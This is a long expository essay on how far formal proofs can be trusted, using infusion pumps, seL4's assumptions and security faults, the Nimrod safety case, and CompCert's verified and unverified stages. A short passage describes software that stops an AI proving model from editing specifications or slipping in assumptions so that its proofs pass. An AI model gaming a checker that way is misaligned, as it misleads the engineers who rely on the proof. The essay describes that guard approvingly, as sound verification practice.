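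Human programmers use the same device openly to postpone work. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes researchers learning Verus by verifying a linked list, a common way of storing data. Their first version used assume statements instead of proving important steps, and one of the main aims of their later versions was to remove those statements.

Premises can also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept a proof of safety for any pump. No pump can satisfy such premises, so a and b are both zero. The contradiction can be hard to notice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports on an AI-written formal version of a published result about Fresnel integrals, which physicists use to describe light. The formal version passed an automatic check that it was faithful to the original, but a review of the proof found that two of its hypotheses could not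 both be true. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

Strelbytska and colleagues counted how many formal statements needed no proof, either because they were trivial or because they were empty in this way. An AI translator produced 13,608 statements that it judged provable, and the checker accepted 1,235 of them (9%) before anyone had written a proof. For a translator that followed fixed rules, the checker accepted 145 of 6,070 (about 2%). The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two translators succeeded on different material. But the AI translator had more freedom, since its job included repairing statements that were true only under unstated assumptions.

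An engineer offered a proof should therefore ask when the company settled on the premises. If it settled on them before anyone attempted the proof, it can't have chosen them to get past steps where the proof got stuck. Strelbytska and colleagues enforce this with software that stops the proving model from editing the specification and checks for inserted assumptions before accepting any work. A hospital could similarly write the theorem itself and ask the maker to supply only the proof.

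She should also ask who chose the premises. The newcomer's programmers might honestly believe that nobody pauses a pump during treatment, but a ward nurse would have told them that people do.

Whether she can check the premises matters most. If she can establish that they are all true, how the company chose them no longer matters. An assumption added at the last minute may even be useful. For example, the hospital can make "nobody pauses the pump" true by disabling the pause button. But the premise "the controller always closes the valve in time" doesn't help her, because checking it is as hard as checking that the pump is safe.

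### Turning the argument round

Someone who finds a proof's conclusion hard to believe may decide that a premise is false. Given "if A, then B", logicians call inferring B from A *modus ponens* and inferring not-A from not-B *modus tollens*, which is the source of the saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* connects this reversal with the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than he was of the premises in any argument that he couldn't know he had them.

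A valid proof rules out only b, so it doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Suppose the engineer has compared the amount of drug left in a pump's bags with the pump's records, and is now 95% confident that the pump gives overdoses. She also has 85% credence in the premises about its sensor and clock. Then the maker publishes a proof.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
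| Premises hold, safe (a) | 4% | 21% |
| Premises hold, unsafe (b) | 81% | 0 |
| A premise fails, safe (c) | 1% | 5% |
| A premise fails, unsafe (d) | 14% | 74% |

The proof raises her credence in safety from 5% to 26%, but it lowers her credence in the premises more, from 85% to 21%. She is right to doubt the premises rather than accept the conclusion, because her evidence of overdoses came from the bags and is stronger than her evidence for the premises. She also now has a good reason to test the sensor.

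But she can't keep both of her old opinions, because a credence of 85% in the premises and 95% in danger would require a credence of at least 80% in b, which the proof has ruled out. She would be stubborn if she accepted the proof, trusted the sensor as much as before and still called the pump just as dangerous. She would also be stubborn if she blamed "some premise or other" but refused to test any of them, or if she distrusted the sensor in this pump but relied on the same model of sensor in another.

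*One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that the reversal can be used to justify fanaticism. It quotes Thomas Nagel's account of the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compared a believer to a man who remembers that he didn't commit a crime, despite convincing evidence against him. Nagel says that people who read the Bible's chronology literally could dismiss the scientific evidence in the same way. The accused man has more reason than they do to dismiss the evidence, because he has tested his memory on many other occasions and found it mostly reliable.

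A reasonable reversal can still be wrong. Einstein thought quantum mechanics implied a "spooky action at a distance" that could not be real, and he counted this against the theory. The essay quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who says experiments some 40 or 50 years later vindicated quantum mechanics. Physicists could settle the question because the consequence Einstein objected to was testable.

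### Moore's proof of an external world

Moore also gave an argument of his own against people who doubt that anything exists outside the mind. He held up a hand and argued, in effect, that this was a hand, that a hand is a material object, and that a material world therefore exists. The argument is valid and nearly everyone accepts its premises, yet most philosophers think it proves nothing.

Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, argues that Moore's evidence for his premise depends on the conclusion. He compares it to being woken by a bright light outside the window, which may be evidence of a full moon or of a parked car, depending on what the sleeper already knows about the phase of the moon. Moore's experience of seeing a hand is evidence of a hand only if he already has reason to think that there is a material world and that his senses reveal it. If he had reason to believe he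 was a handless brain in a vat, the same experience would be evidence that a computer was creating the illusion. Moore may know that he has a hand, but this can't give him a new reason to believe in a material world. Wright and Martin Davies call this a failure of transmission, meaning that the support for the premise doesn't carry over to the conclusion.

An argument can carry support from one kind of evidence to its conclusion but not from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) uses Wright's example of Jessica and Jocelyn, indistinguishable twins. Someone sees a girl who looks like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she isn't Jocelyn. The girl's appearance can't support the conclusion that she isn't Jocelyn, because Jocelyn would look the same. But if her passport identifies her as Jessica, it supports both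 the premise and the conclusion.

In a paper published in French as *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, James Pryor defends Moore by arguing that seeing a hand justifies people in believing there is a hand unless they have some reason to doubt it. They don't first need a reason to believe in a material world, so Moore's experience gives him further justification for his conclusion that there is one. Pryor thinks the argument fails only as a means of persuasion, since anyone who already doubts the material world will also distrust the experience of seeing a hand.

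The encyclopedia also describes Roger White's reply, which is based on probability. If Moore were a brain in a vat and a computer were feeding him the illusion of a hand, he would have exactly the same experience. An experience can't be evidence against a hypothesis that predicts it, so Moore's experience can't be evidence that he isn't such a brain. White's argument applies to versions of Moore's proof that aim to rule out a particular deception, and other philosophers have disputed it. Annalisa Coliva takes a position between Wright's and Pryor's. She holds that people must assume there is a material world before they can learn anything by looking, but that they neither have nor need a justification for this assumption.

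Wright's account has also needed revision. Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn’t*, look for general conditions under which support carries over from premises to conclusion. The encyclopedia credits them and Wright himself with examples in which evidence for a premise depends on prior support for the conclusion but still seems to strengthen that support. An argument with circular support may therefore still have some value.

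This dispute matters less for engineers than it might seem. Pryor defends this kind of immediate trust for perception but allows that other beliefs need support in advance. For example, someone who plans to walk to parking space 15 and drive home has reason to expect to do so only if she has reason to think her car is still there. Trusting a flow sensor is more like expecting to drive home than like Moore trusting his eyesight, so nobody should trust the sensor's readings without some reason to think it works.

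### A plant that has never had an accident

Suppose a chemical plant has a proof that its reactor can't overheat if the temperature sensor behaves as a mathematical model describes. The safety engineer believes the premise about the sensor because the plant has run for 30 years without an accident. She had already counted that record when she judged the plant to be safe, so she counts it twice if she now uses the proof to argue that the plant must be safe.

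She can find out how much the proof adds by asking how much she would trust the sensor model if she learned that the plant was unsafe. Suppose she puts the risk of overheating at 5% before she hears of the proof. If she trusts the model because of the safety record, she would lose most of that trust on learning that the plant was unsafe. She might then give the model a 10% chance of being right, so the covered risk is half a percentage point (10% of 5%), and the proof lowers the risk from 5% to 4.5%. But suppose she has compared the sensor with an accurate thermometer across its whole range, and would still be 90% sure of the model if the plant were unsafe. The covered risk is then 4.5 percentage points, and the proof lowers the risk to about 0.5%.

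Years of normal readings can't replace the thermometer, because a sensor stuck at its normal value would produce the same readings. By White's reasoning, the readings are therefore no evidence that the sensor isn't stuck.

Britain's Royal Air Force relied on a long record of this kind for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. It had commissioned a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, though not a formal proof. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books's *Normalisation of Deviance*. In September 2006, the year after it was completed, Nimrod XV230 was lost over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He wrote that a careful one would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss,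 in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

*A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, from Human Factors 101, explains that the team's task had been to show from old documents that the Nimrod was safe, rather than to look for gaps. A team with that task is about as likely to produce a reassuring document for a dangerous aircraft as for a safe one, so the document should hardly have changed anyone's confidence. The flying record was also less reassuring than it looked. In *Piper 25*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that the Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm.

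## Assumptions about the machine in the seL4 operating-system kernel

The seL4 operating-system kernel has had a computer-checked proof of correctness since 2009. Its developers publish the assumptions behind the proof and announce the security faults they fix, so anyone can compare the assumptions with the faults found later.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It divides memory and processor time between programs and keeps them from interfering with each other, so one mistake in it can bring down everything on the machine. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. The designers of seL4, including Heiser, kept it to 10,000 to 12,000 lines by moving file systems, networking and device drivers into ordinary programs. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024, and it also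 runs in uncrewed aircraft. A pump maker could put the dose controller and the wireless software on one processor and rely on seL4 to stop the wireless software from tampering with the controller.

### What the developers have proved

The first theorem is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways that its specification allows. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved it in two steps. Their abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does but not how. For example, it allows the kernel to choose any ready program to run next. A second, more detailed specification requires the kernel to choose by searching a set of queues in order of priority. The team proved that every step of the C code matches a step in the detailed specification, and that every step there matches one in the abstract specification.

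The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. If its assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop. The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", which marks an unproved step in their proof assistant, Isabelle.

Code that follows its specification can still be insecure if the specification is bad, so researchers also proved that the specification enforces security. In 2011 they proved integrity (a program can't change data without authorisation), and in 2013 confidentiality (a program can't learn other programs' data without authorisation). On some processors, a tool also proves that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so the developers don't have to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of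 lines long.

Each proof applies to particular configurations, meaning a processor together with a choice of settings. This is how things stand on the main processor families, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs:

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
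|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes (since August 2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

A "yes" means that the proof covers at least one configuration, but not necessarily all. On 32-bit Arm, for instance, the security proofs don't apply in hypervisor mode, where the kernel hosts other operating systems as virtual machines. No proof yet covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once. Proofcraft completed the first correctness proof of the real-time version of seL4, for RISC-V, only in June 2026.

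Users therefore need to check that they are running the kernel that was verified. Until July 2026, one option for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode had different defaults in release and verification builds, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). Anyone who kept the release default got a kernel slightly different from the verified one.

### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* begins with code that nobody has proved correct. On Arm, about 340 lines are in assembly language, which corresponds almost directly to the processor's instructions. They mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel, including saving one program's registers (the processor's small internal stores) and loading another's. About 1,200 more lines start the kernel. The proof starts after that, with the kernel already loaded into memory and in a consistent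 state.

The developers also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it stays within its operating conditions. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory would break this assumption. So would Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. Heiser writes that the proof's guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

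A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The kernel must sometimes clear those copies or write them back to main memory, and the proof assumes that these operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. The seL4 Foundation adds that this is true "if they are used correctly".

Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so the developers assume that such devices are either absent or well behaved. System builders can make this true by leaving the devices out or verifying their drivers. Many processors can also restrict which memory a device may reach, but no verified configuration accounts for that hardware.

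One part of the proof depends on trusting the developers' judgement. The kernel controls the tables that determine how memory addresses work, and those tables also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers assume that this memory behaves normally, and they justify the assumption by proving a list of conditions that they drew up themselves. The proof assistant did not check that the list was complete.

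Finally, they assume that their logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly, but they tell anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

Programmers probably also assume that the kernel does what its manual describes. Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved this. Researchers verified part of a library for seL4 by assuming, for example, that a program which waits for a signal gets it and finds everything else as it left it. To prove that from the abstract specification, Sison's group has to reason about how the kernel handles the request to wait, then any number of unrelated requests from other programs, and then the signal. They have almost finished the proofs for a few cases.

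### A premise that the developers know to be false

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case". The proof covers the kernel's storage channels, in which one program leaves information in memory or a register where another can read it. It doesn't cover timing channels.

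Suppose a program that holds a secret key shares a processor with a spy program. The spy fills the cache with its own data and waits while the other program runs. Then it reads its data back and times each read. A slow read means the other program has pushed that data out of the cache, which reveals something about which memory the other program used. If that memory use depended on the key, the spy has learned something about the key. A program can leak a secret this way without being malicious. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018 and 2019, used fragments of innocent programs to send secrets through timing channels.

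If an evaluator takes the premise literally, the proof is worth nothing to her, because she knows the premise is false and has already ruled out every case that the proof rules out. But she can weaken the conclusion until it no longer needs that premise. The theorem then states only that secrets don't leak through storage channels, and its value depends on how much of the risk came from those channels.

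Suppose she puts the chance of a leak through storage channels at 12% and, independently, the chance of a leak through timing at 40%. Her total risk is 47%, and the proof lowers it only to 40%. On a processor that clears its caches between programs, she might put the timing risk at 1%. The same proof would then cut the total from 13% to 1%.

The proofs of functional correctness and integrity don't need this assumption. The wireless software in a pump might work out a patient's dose by timing its own reads, but the integrity proof still covers any attempt to change the dose.

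Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) explained in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the method used to verify seL4 "has no concept of time". For years nobody knew how to prove anything about timing in a kernel like this. In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues instead collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on the verified kernel.

A kernel could close these channels by dividing the shared hardware between programs. It can give each program its own portion of the large outer caches, but the caches inside each core are too small to divide, so the kernel has to clear them before it switches programs. Clearing takes longer when there is more data to write back, and this difference in time would itself leak information, so the kernel must wait until the longest possible clearing time has passed. When Qian Ge and colleagues built this into an experimental version of seL4,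 they found that current x86 and Arm processors keep some internal state that no instruction can reset. Nils Wistoff and colleagues therefore added an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor that resets everything inside the core and then waits for a fixed time. The instruction closed all the known channels of this type on that processor and required 0.4% more silicon.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, showed how to prove that such a design succeeds. An exact proof would require knowing the order in which a processor uses its caches, which manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified. Buckley and colleagues instead track every address that a program might touch. They proved that if those addresses stay within the program's own portion, and the hardware meets a list of stated conditions, no order of access can leak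 anything through timing. Their theorem is separate from the existing seL4 proofs, assumes a single core, and does not cover leaks through temperature, power use or other physical effects.

Sison reports that the group is still connecting this work to the main proofs, and that one RISC-V platform now has all the hardware features they need. If the group succeeds, it will replace the false premise that no timing channels exist with the premise that the processor meets a published list of conditions, which manufacturers can design for and buyers can test.

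### Seventeen years of defects

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect since 2009 in the verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines long. The developers have found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore kernel. Even in verified configurations, they have found small defects in every class of code or assumption that the proofs leave out, including the start-up code and their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

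A common rule of thumb, which Heiser quotes, is one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, or 10 to 30 in a kernel of this size. Finding none in that time is good evidence that Isabelle checked the proof correctly and that the developers' model of the C language is accurate. (Testers of CompCert, a verified compiler, had a similar experience with its proved parts.)

But this is the project's own count, and it depends on what the project counts as a defect in verified code. If the verified C code triggers a cache operation at the wrong moment and the machine crashes, the developers attribute the crash to a false assumption about caches. That is fair, since the theorem never covered the case, but it means the count excludes a crash that users still experience.

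### Two faults in verified configurations

Version 16.0.0 of seL4 came out on 22 July 2026, after the developers set out to check their assumptions. The seL4 Foundation announced three security fixes, two of which affected verified configurations.

One bug in seL4 could crash 32-bit Arm systems. In seL4, a program can use a block of memory only if it holds a capability for it, a token that the kernel issues and checks. A program could make a block of memory accessible, remove the table that made it accessible, and keep the outdated capability. If it then requested cache maintenance on the block, the kernel didn't check whether the block was still accessible. The processor raised a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed. The bug was in every earlier version, in all 32-bit Arm configurations outside hypervisor mode, and the foundation rated it critical. Four months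 earlier, Heiser had listed crashes among the things that the verification rules out, though he added that users must still trust the assumptions.

The other fault was in hypervisor mode on Arm. The kernel failed to save and restore one register when it switched between virtual machines, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The overwrite required precise timing, and the foundation rated the fault medium. The fault affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm and every version since 9.0.0 on 64-bit Arm. The theorem didn't rule it out because the developers had assumed that the code for switching registers was correct.

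The third fault was the most dangerous, but it has no bearing on the proofs because it affected only an unverified configuration. On x86 processors, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together make the kernel jump to an address they chose and run their own code with full control of the machine. There is a verified x86 configuration, but it doesn't include the feature that contained the fault.

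Two years earlier, every security fix was for a problem outside what the proofs covered, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). One fixed another crash in cache maintenance, on then-unverified 64-bit Arm configurations. It occurred when a program asked the kernel to discard cached data for memory the program could only read, which the processor did not allow. In another case, the kernel had cleared memory in the cache but not yet in main memory, so a program reading main memory directly could still see the old contents. The foundation conceded that this broke functional correctness in a sense.

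The release notes correctly listed 32-bit Arm as unaffected by the 2024 crash. But the crash showed that the developers could misjudge when a cache operation is safe, so an evaluator who read the notes had reason to trust the same assumption a little less on 32-bit Arm.

### Premises that hold in some runs and fail in others

The assumption about caches is that the kernel always uses cache operations correctly. Before July 2026, some sequence of requests would have made this false on every verified 32-bit Arm kernel outside hypervisor mode. So, strictly, the claim that all the premises hold had been false for as long as the proof had existed. If the premises are treated as a single claim that is true or false once and for all, the proof was of no use to the users of those kernels.

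The change to summer time makes the premise about the pump's clock false on one day a year, but the proof still protects patients on the other 364 days.

It is better to ask whether the premises hold in a particular run, from switching the machine on to switching it off. The theorem covers every possible run of the model, so if the caches, registers and devices do only what the model allows during a real run, the kernel meets its specification throughout that run. This is true even if some other sequence of requests, which no program made in that run, might have crashed the machine. If a premise fails partway through, the guarantee still holds up to that moment, because Klein and colleagues matched the code to the specification one step at a time.

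The hospital engineer's four possibilities can then describe a single run, and the risk that the proof doesn't cover is at most the chance that a premise fails during that run.

Reading premises this way doesn't help with all of them. On ordinary processors, timing channels exist in every run, so the premise that the model includes all channels is always false. Failures can also cluster. If the start-up code is wrong for a particular circuit board, it may be wrong every time that board starts.

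Confidentiality needs extra care because it is a property of pairs of runs. The theorem states that if two runs differ only in the secret, the spy sees the same thing in both. To apply it, an engineer needs the premises to hold both in the run that happened and in the run that would have happened with a different secret.

### Accidents and attackers

Suppose a mistake in some other program causes a pump to make the fatal cache request in one run in a million. A patient connected to it for a day faces little risk from this. A hospital group with 1,000 pumps, each restarted daily, has 365,000 runs a year, so the chance of at least one crash in a year is about 31% if the runs are independent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when a pump stops, but the rarity of the fault does give protection, and the group can estimate how much.

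The estimate is useless against an attacker who can make the request, because the attacker can produce the one run in a million on the first attempt. The engineer then has to ask whether the attacker could cause any run that breaks a premise, however rarely such runs occur by accident.

The developers and a user argued over this on the project's mailing list after the 2024 release. The user, who wrote as Hugo V.C., asked whether the faults endangered a demonstration web server that ran Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. Indan Zupancic, another contributor, replied that they mattered only if a system ran untrusted code, since no properly written program would make such a request. Zupancic explained that, in the case of the cache fault, "seL4 was more permissive than the actual hardware".

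According to Gerwin Klein (2024), first author of the 2009 paper, an attacker on the network would need to take full control of Linux, break out of it into the program that manages the virtual machine, find a suitable capability there, make some memory read-only and then send the request. Klein rated the risk as very low and said the worst outcome was that the system would halt.

Hugo V.C. (2024) was not persuaded. He thought control of Linux was easy to get, and he wanted to be able to give it to his users anyway, which would complete the first step of an attack. He also said it had taken him a few months to exploit a 2007 flaw that was supposed to be almost impossible to exploit. He could tolerate a halt, but a halt during surgery could kill the patient.

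Klein's list shows how many separate things had to go wrong, but it doesn't give their joint probability, because an attacker works on each step until it succeeds. The cost of that work is also falling. In 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Two packets could crash any server running OpenBSD, and auditors and automated tests had missed the flaw for 27 years. VentureBeat put the cost of the search at about $20,000.

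At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attackers to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody did. This is some evidence that the drone was secure, but only against people with similar skills and time.

The people who build a system can protect it further by limiting what attackers can make it do. The fatal request on 32-bit Arm needs certain capabilities, and Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building systems on seL4, don't give those to their components. A hospital whose pumps were built with either framework would have been protected from the fault before anybody discovered it. The engineer can check which components hold which capabilities, but she would have been unlikely to find the cache fault herself.

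### Defects that the proof removed

The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team thought another similar kernel and its proof would take 8.

While proving that the detailed specification matched the abstract one, Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these corrected design mistakes, such as a missing check on a program's request. By the time they began verifying the C code, students had used the kernel in several projects and other developers were adapting it to x86 processors. That work had exposed 16 defects, and the verification found another 144.

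The kernel had 8,700 lines of C at the time, so the 160 defects come to about 18 per 1,000 lines. Comparing 16 with 144 is a little unfair to testing, because a few student projects are not a thorough test programme. But most of the 144 were simple slips that you might expect people to notice. On Arm, for example, the hardware returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. The code handled this correctly almost everywhere, but in one place it checked for zero. Many of the slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

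The rule for updating on a proof assumes that the program stays fixed, so the proof shows that it never contained a mistake. The seL4 team, however, started with a program that had many mistakes and ended with a repaired one. If the newcomer's engineers do the same with their pump, the 35% chance that the program causes an overdose despite working sensors becomes the chance that it needed repairs, and the repairs make the pump safe in those cases too. The engineer's credence in safety then rises to 95%. This holds even if her doubts began with overdoses in earlier trials, because the repaired mistake can explain those overdoses and she has no new reason to suspect the sensor.

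The corrections that a proof prompts remain useful even if one of its assumptions is false, which partly answers Murray and van Oorschot's question about false assumptions. The cache assumption was wrong for the 32-bit Arm kernels from the beginning, but they still benefited from every correction the proof had prompted.

Work on a proof can also reveal faults before the proof is finished. While working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). Alison Felizzi had found the same fault independently. Several of the repairs in version 16.0.0 came from work on the real-time kernel's proofs, which were still unfinished on 64-bit Arm.

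An engineer who is offered a proof should therefore ask what the verifiers had to fix to complete it. A long list of repairs shows that the program was worse than it looked and that the specification was demanding enough to expose its faults. An empty list is harder to interpret, because either the program was already very good or the specification was too weak.

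## Axioms, language models and the scope of the theorem in the CompCert compiler

A pump whose source code has a valid proof can still give an overdose if the compiler makes a mistake in turning that code into processor instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a copy of GCC, a widely used compiler for the language C, that shipped with a version of Ubuntu Linux. It compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned "true".

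The seL4 developers guard against such mistakes by checking the machine code of a verified kernel against its C code. Another approach is to prove once that the compiler translates every program correctly. Xavier Leroy started the CompCert project to do this for a compiler that handles almost all of C. The project made its first public release in 2008, and in March 2026 the compiler passed qualification for an onboard computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The nuclear supplier Framatome also uses it but avoids the extensions that the proof doesn't cover, as Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*.

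### What the theorem promises

*Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (Monniaux, 2024) summarises the theorem. If CompCert successfully compiles a program that has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program produces the same externally visible events as the source code. For the pump, those events would include every signal to the valve.

"Undefined behaviour" is the C standard's term for actions whose results it doesn't restrict at all, such as writing past the end of a list. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds in the 1999 standard. If the pump's controller ever does one of these things, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next, so the engineers need a separate argument that it never does. Tools such as Astrée, which analyses C programs without running them, can supply one.

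Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, write the conclusion as

Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(t),

where s is the source program, t is the compiled program and Behav is the set of things a program might do. Everything the compiled program might do is something the source program allows. The two sets needn't be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For instance, a compiler can evaluate the inputs to a function in any order, and CompCert may settle on one.

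The theorem is weaker than it seems because it applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a pump that never opened its valve would satisfy an upper limit on the dose. Testers have made CompCert stop with an internal error several times, none of which contradicted the theorem. These failures are also much less dangerous than a silent mistranslation, because the programmer notices them immediately.

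### From the source file to the processor

Suppose the pump's source code contains the line `if (total > LIMIT) close_valve();`. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* which of the stages this line passes through have a proof.

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | CompCert replaces names such as LIMIT with their values | No |
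| Parsing | It works out the grammatical structure of the code | Mostly |
| Elaboration | It simplifies the code and works out the type of each value, such as a signed or an unsigned number | No |
| Type checking | It checks that the types are consistent | Yes |
| Translation and optimisation | It turns the code into assembly instructions in a series of passes (19 in version 2.4), making it faster on the way | Yes |
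| Expansion | It replaces shorthand instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", with real ones | No |
| Printing | It writes the instructions out as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | Other software, such as GCC's tools, turns the text into machine code and joins it to other files | No |

Some code inside the proved stages needs no proof of its own because proved code checks its results. For example, an unproved routine decides which values to keep in which processor registers. If its choices fail the check, CompCert stops compiling instead of producing an incorrect program.

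The trusted base also includes the tools used to build CompCert. Its developers wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Coq translates this code into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable program.

The theorem also depends on two mathematical models, one of C and one of the processor's assembly language. A standard written in English officially defines C, and the processor makers' manuals define the assembly language, but no proof can show that the models match these documents. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser of seL4, who explains that his project doesn't rely on CompCert because the seL4 proofs use a different logic and their own model of C, and nobody can be certain that the two models of C agree. A programmer who verified a kernel using one model and compiled it with a compiler verified using the other would have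 two valid proofs, but together they might not show that the compiled kernel is correct.

### Six years of computing time

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for bugs in compilers. Each random program prints a single number that summarises the result of its calculations. The testers compile it with several compilers and run all the versions. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the testers usually suspect the one in the minority. This works only if the program has a single correct result, so most of the effort in building Csmith went into avoiding undefined behaviour and anything else that could legitimately make the result vary.

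They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert was no exception at first. This function should return 1, because −1 is less than or equal to both 0 and 1:

```c
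int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

CompCert 1.6 produced code that wrongly returned 0 because it treated a comparison as unsigned. The testers found this bug and five like it in the unproved front end, which runs before the proved passes. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction that moved an address by 44,432 bytes, a number too large for the 16 bits the processor allows. The model omitted this limit, so the proved passes produced an instruction that was correct in the model but impossible on the processor. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

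By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent looking. The testers had designed Csmith mainly to test optimising passes, and it had found bugs in those passes in every compiler they tested except CompCert.

CompCert differs from the other compilers in many ways, so its better results might reflect simpler optimisations or more careful programmers. The comparison within CompCert is more convincing, because the same project produced the front end and the optimising passes. Csmith was aimed at the optimising passes but found wrong-code bugs only in the front end. The programmers' care alone doesn't explain that difference, so the proof probably does.

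### What a million clean tests can show

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested newer versions of CompCert, which had gained a new register allocator and inlining, an optimisation Leroy had expected to be hard to verify. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, with a lot of inlining, and found no mistranslations. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that no bugs had yet been found in CompCert's verified parts, despite intensive testing with Csmith and with a second method that alters existing programs in ways that shouldn't change their output.

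If a compiler mistranslates a fraction p of random programs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of three in a million, a million tests would all pass only 5% of the time, so Regehr's results are good evidence against a rate that high. At one in ten million, they would all pass 90% of the time, so the results are very weak evidence about whether CompCert has a bug that rare.

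Regehr used GCC and Clang, the C compiler based on LLVM, for comparison, with their optimisations turned off. Two million tests revealed only one error, a mistranslation by GCC. These results alone give little reason to trust CompCert more than an unoptimised compiler with no proof. Regehr expected both GCC and Clang to mistranslate a few programs in a million with their optimisations on, but even that difference can be hard to detect. In the 2011 study, LLVM 2.8 produced wrong code in about 0.0002% of tests, or two in a million. A compiler with that error rate has about a 14% chance of translating a million programs without a mistake.

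LLVM's developers had reached that rate partly by repairing the bugs that Csmith found. A compiler repaired in this way will do well on Csmith's programs but may do much worse on others. Regehr (2026) saw an extreme case when he tested an unverified C compiler written by the AI model Claude. In somebody else's tests, it had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr used YARPGen, another random program generator, to find bugs and had a second AI model repair them. After 11 repairs, the compiler compiled about 200,000 programs from each generator without a detectable mistranslation. Regehr still thought it undoubtedly had more bugs that neither tool could find.

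That range has large gaps. The programs that the 2011 version of Csmith generated had no text strings, no recursion, and no numbers with fractional parts, which a pump's controller might well use. Comparing compilers also can't reveal a mistake that they all make, although Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

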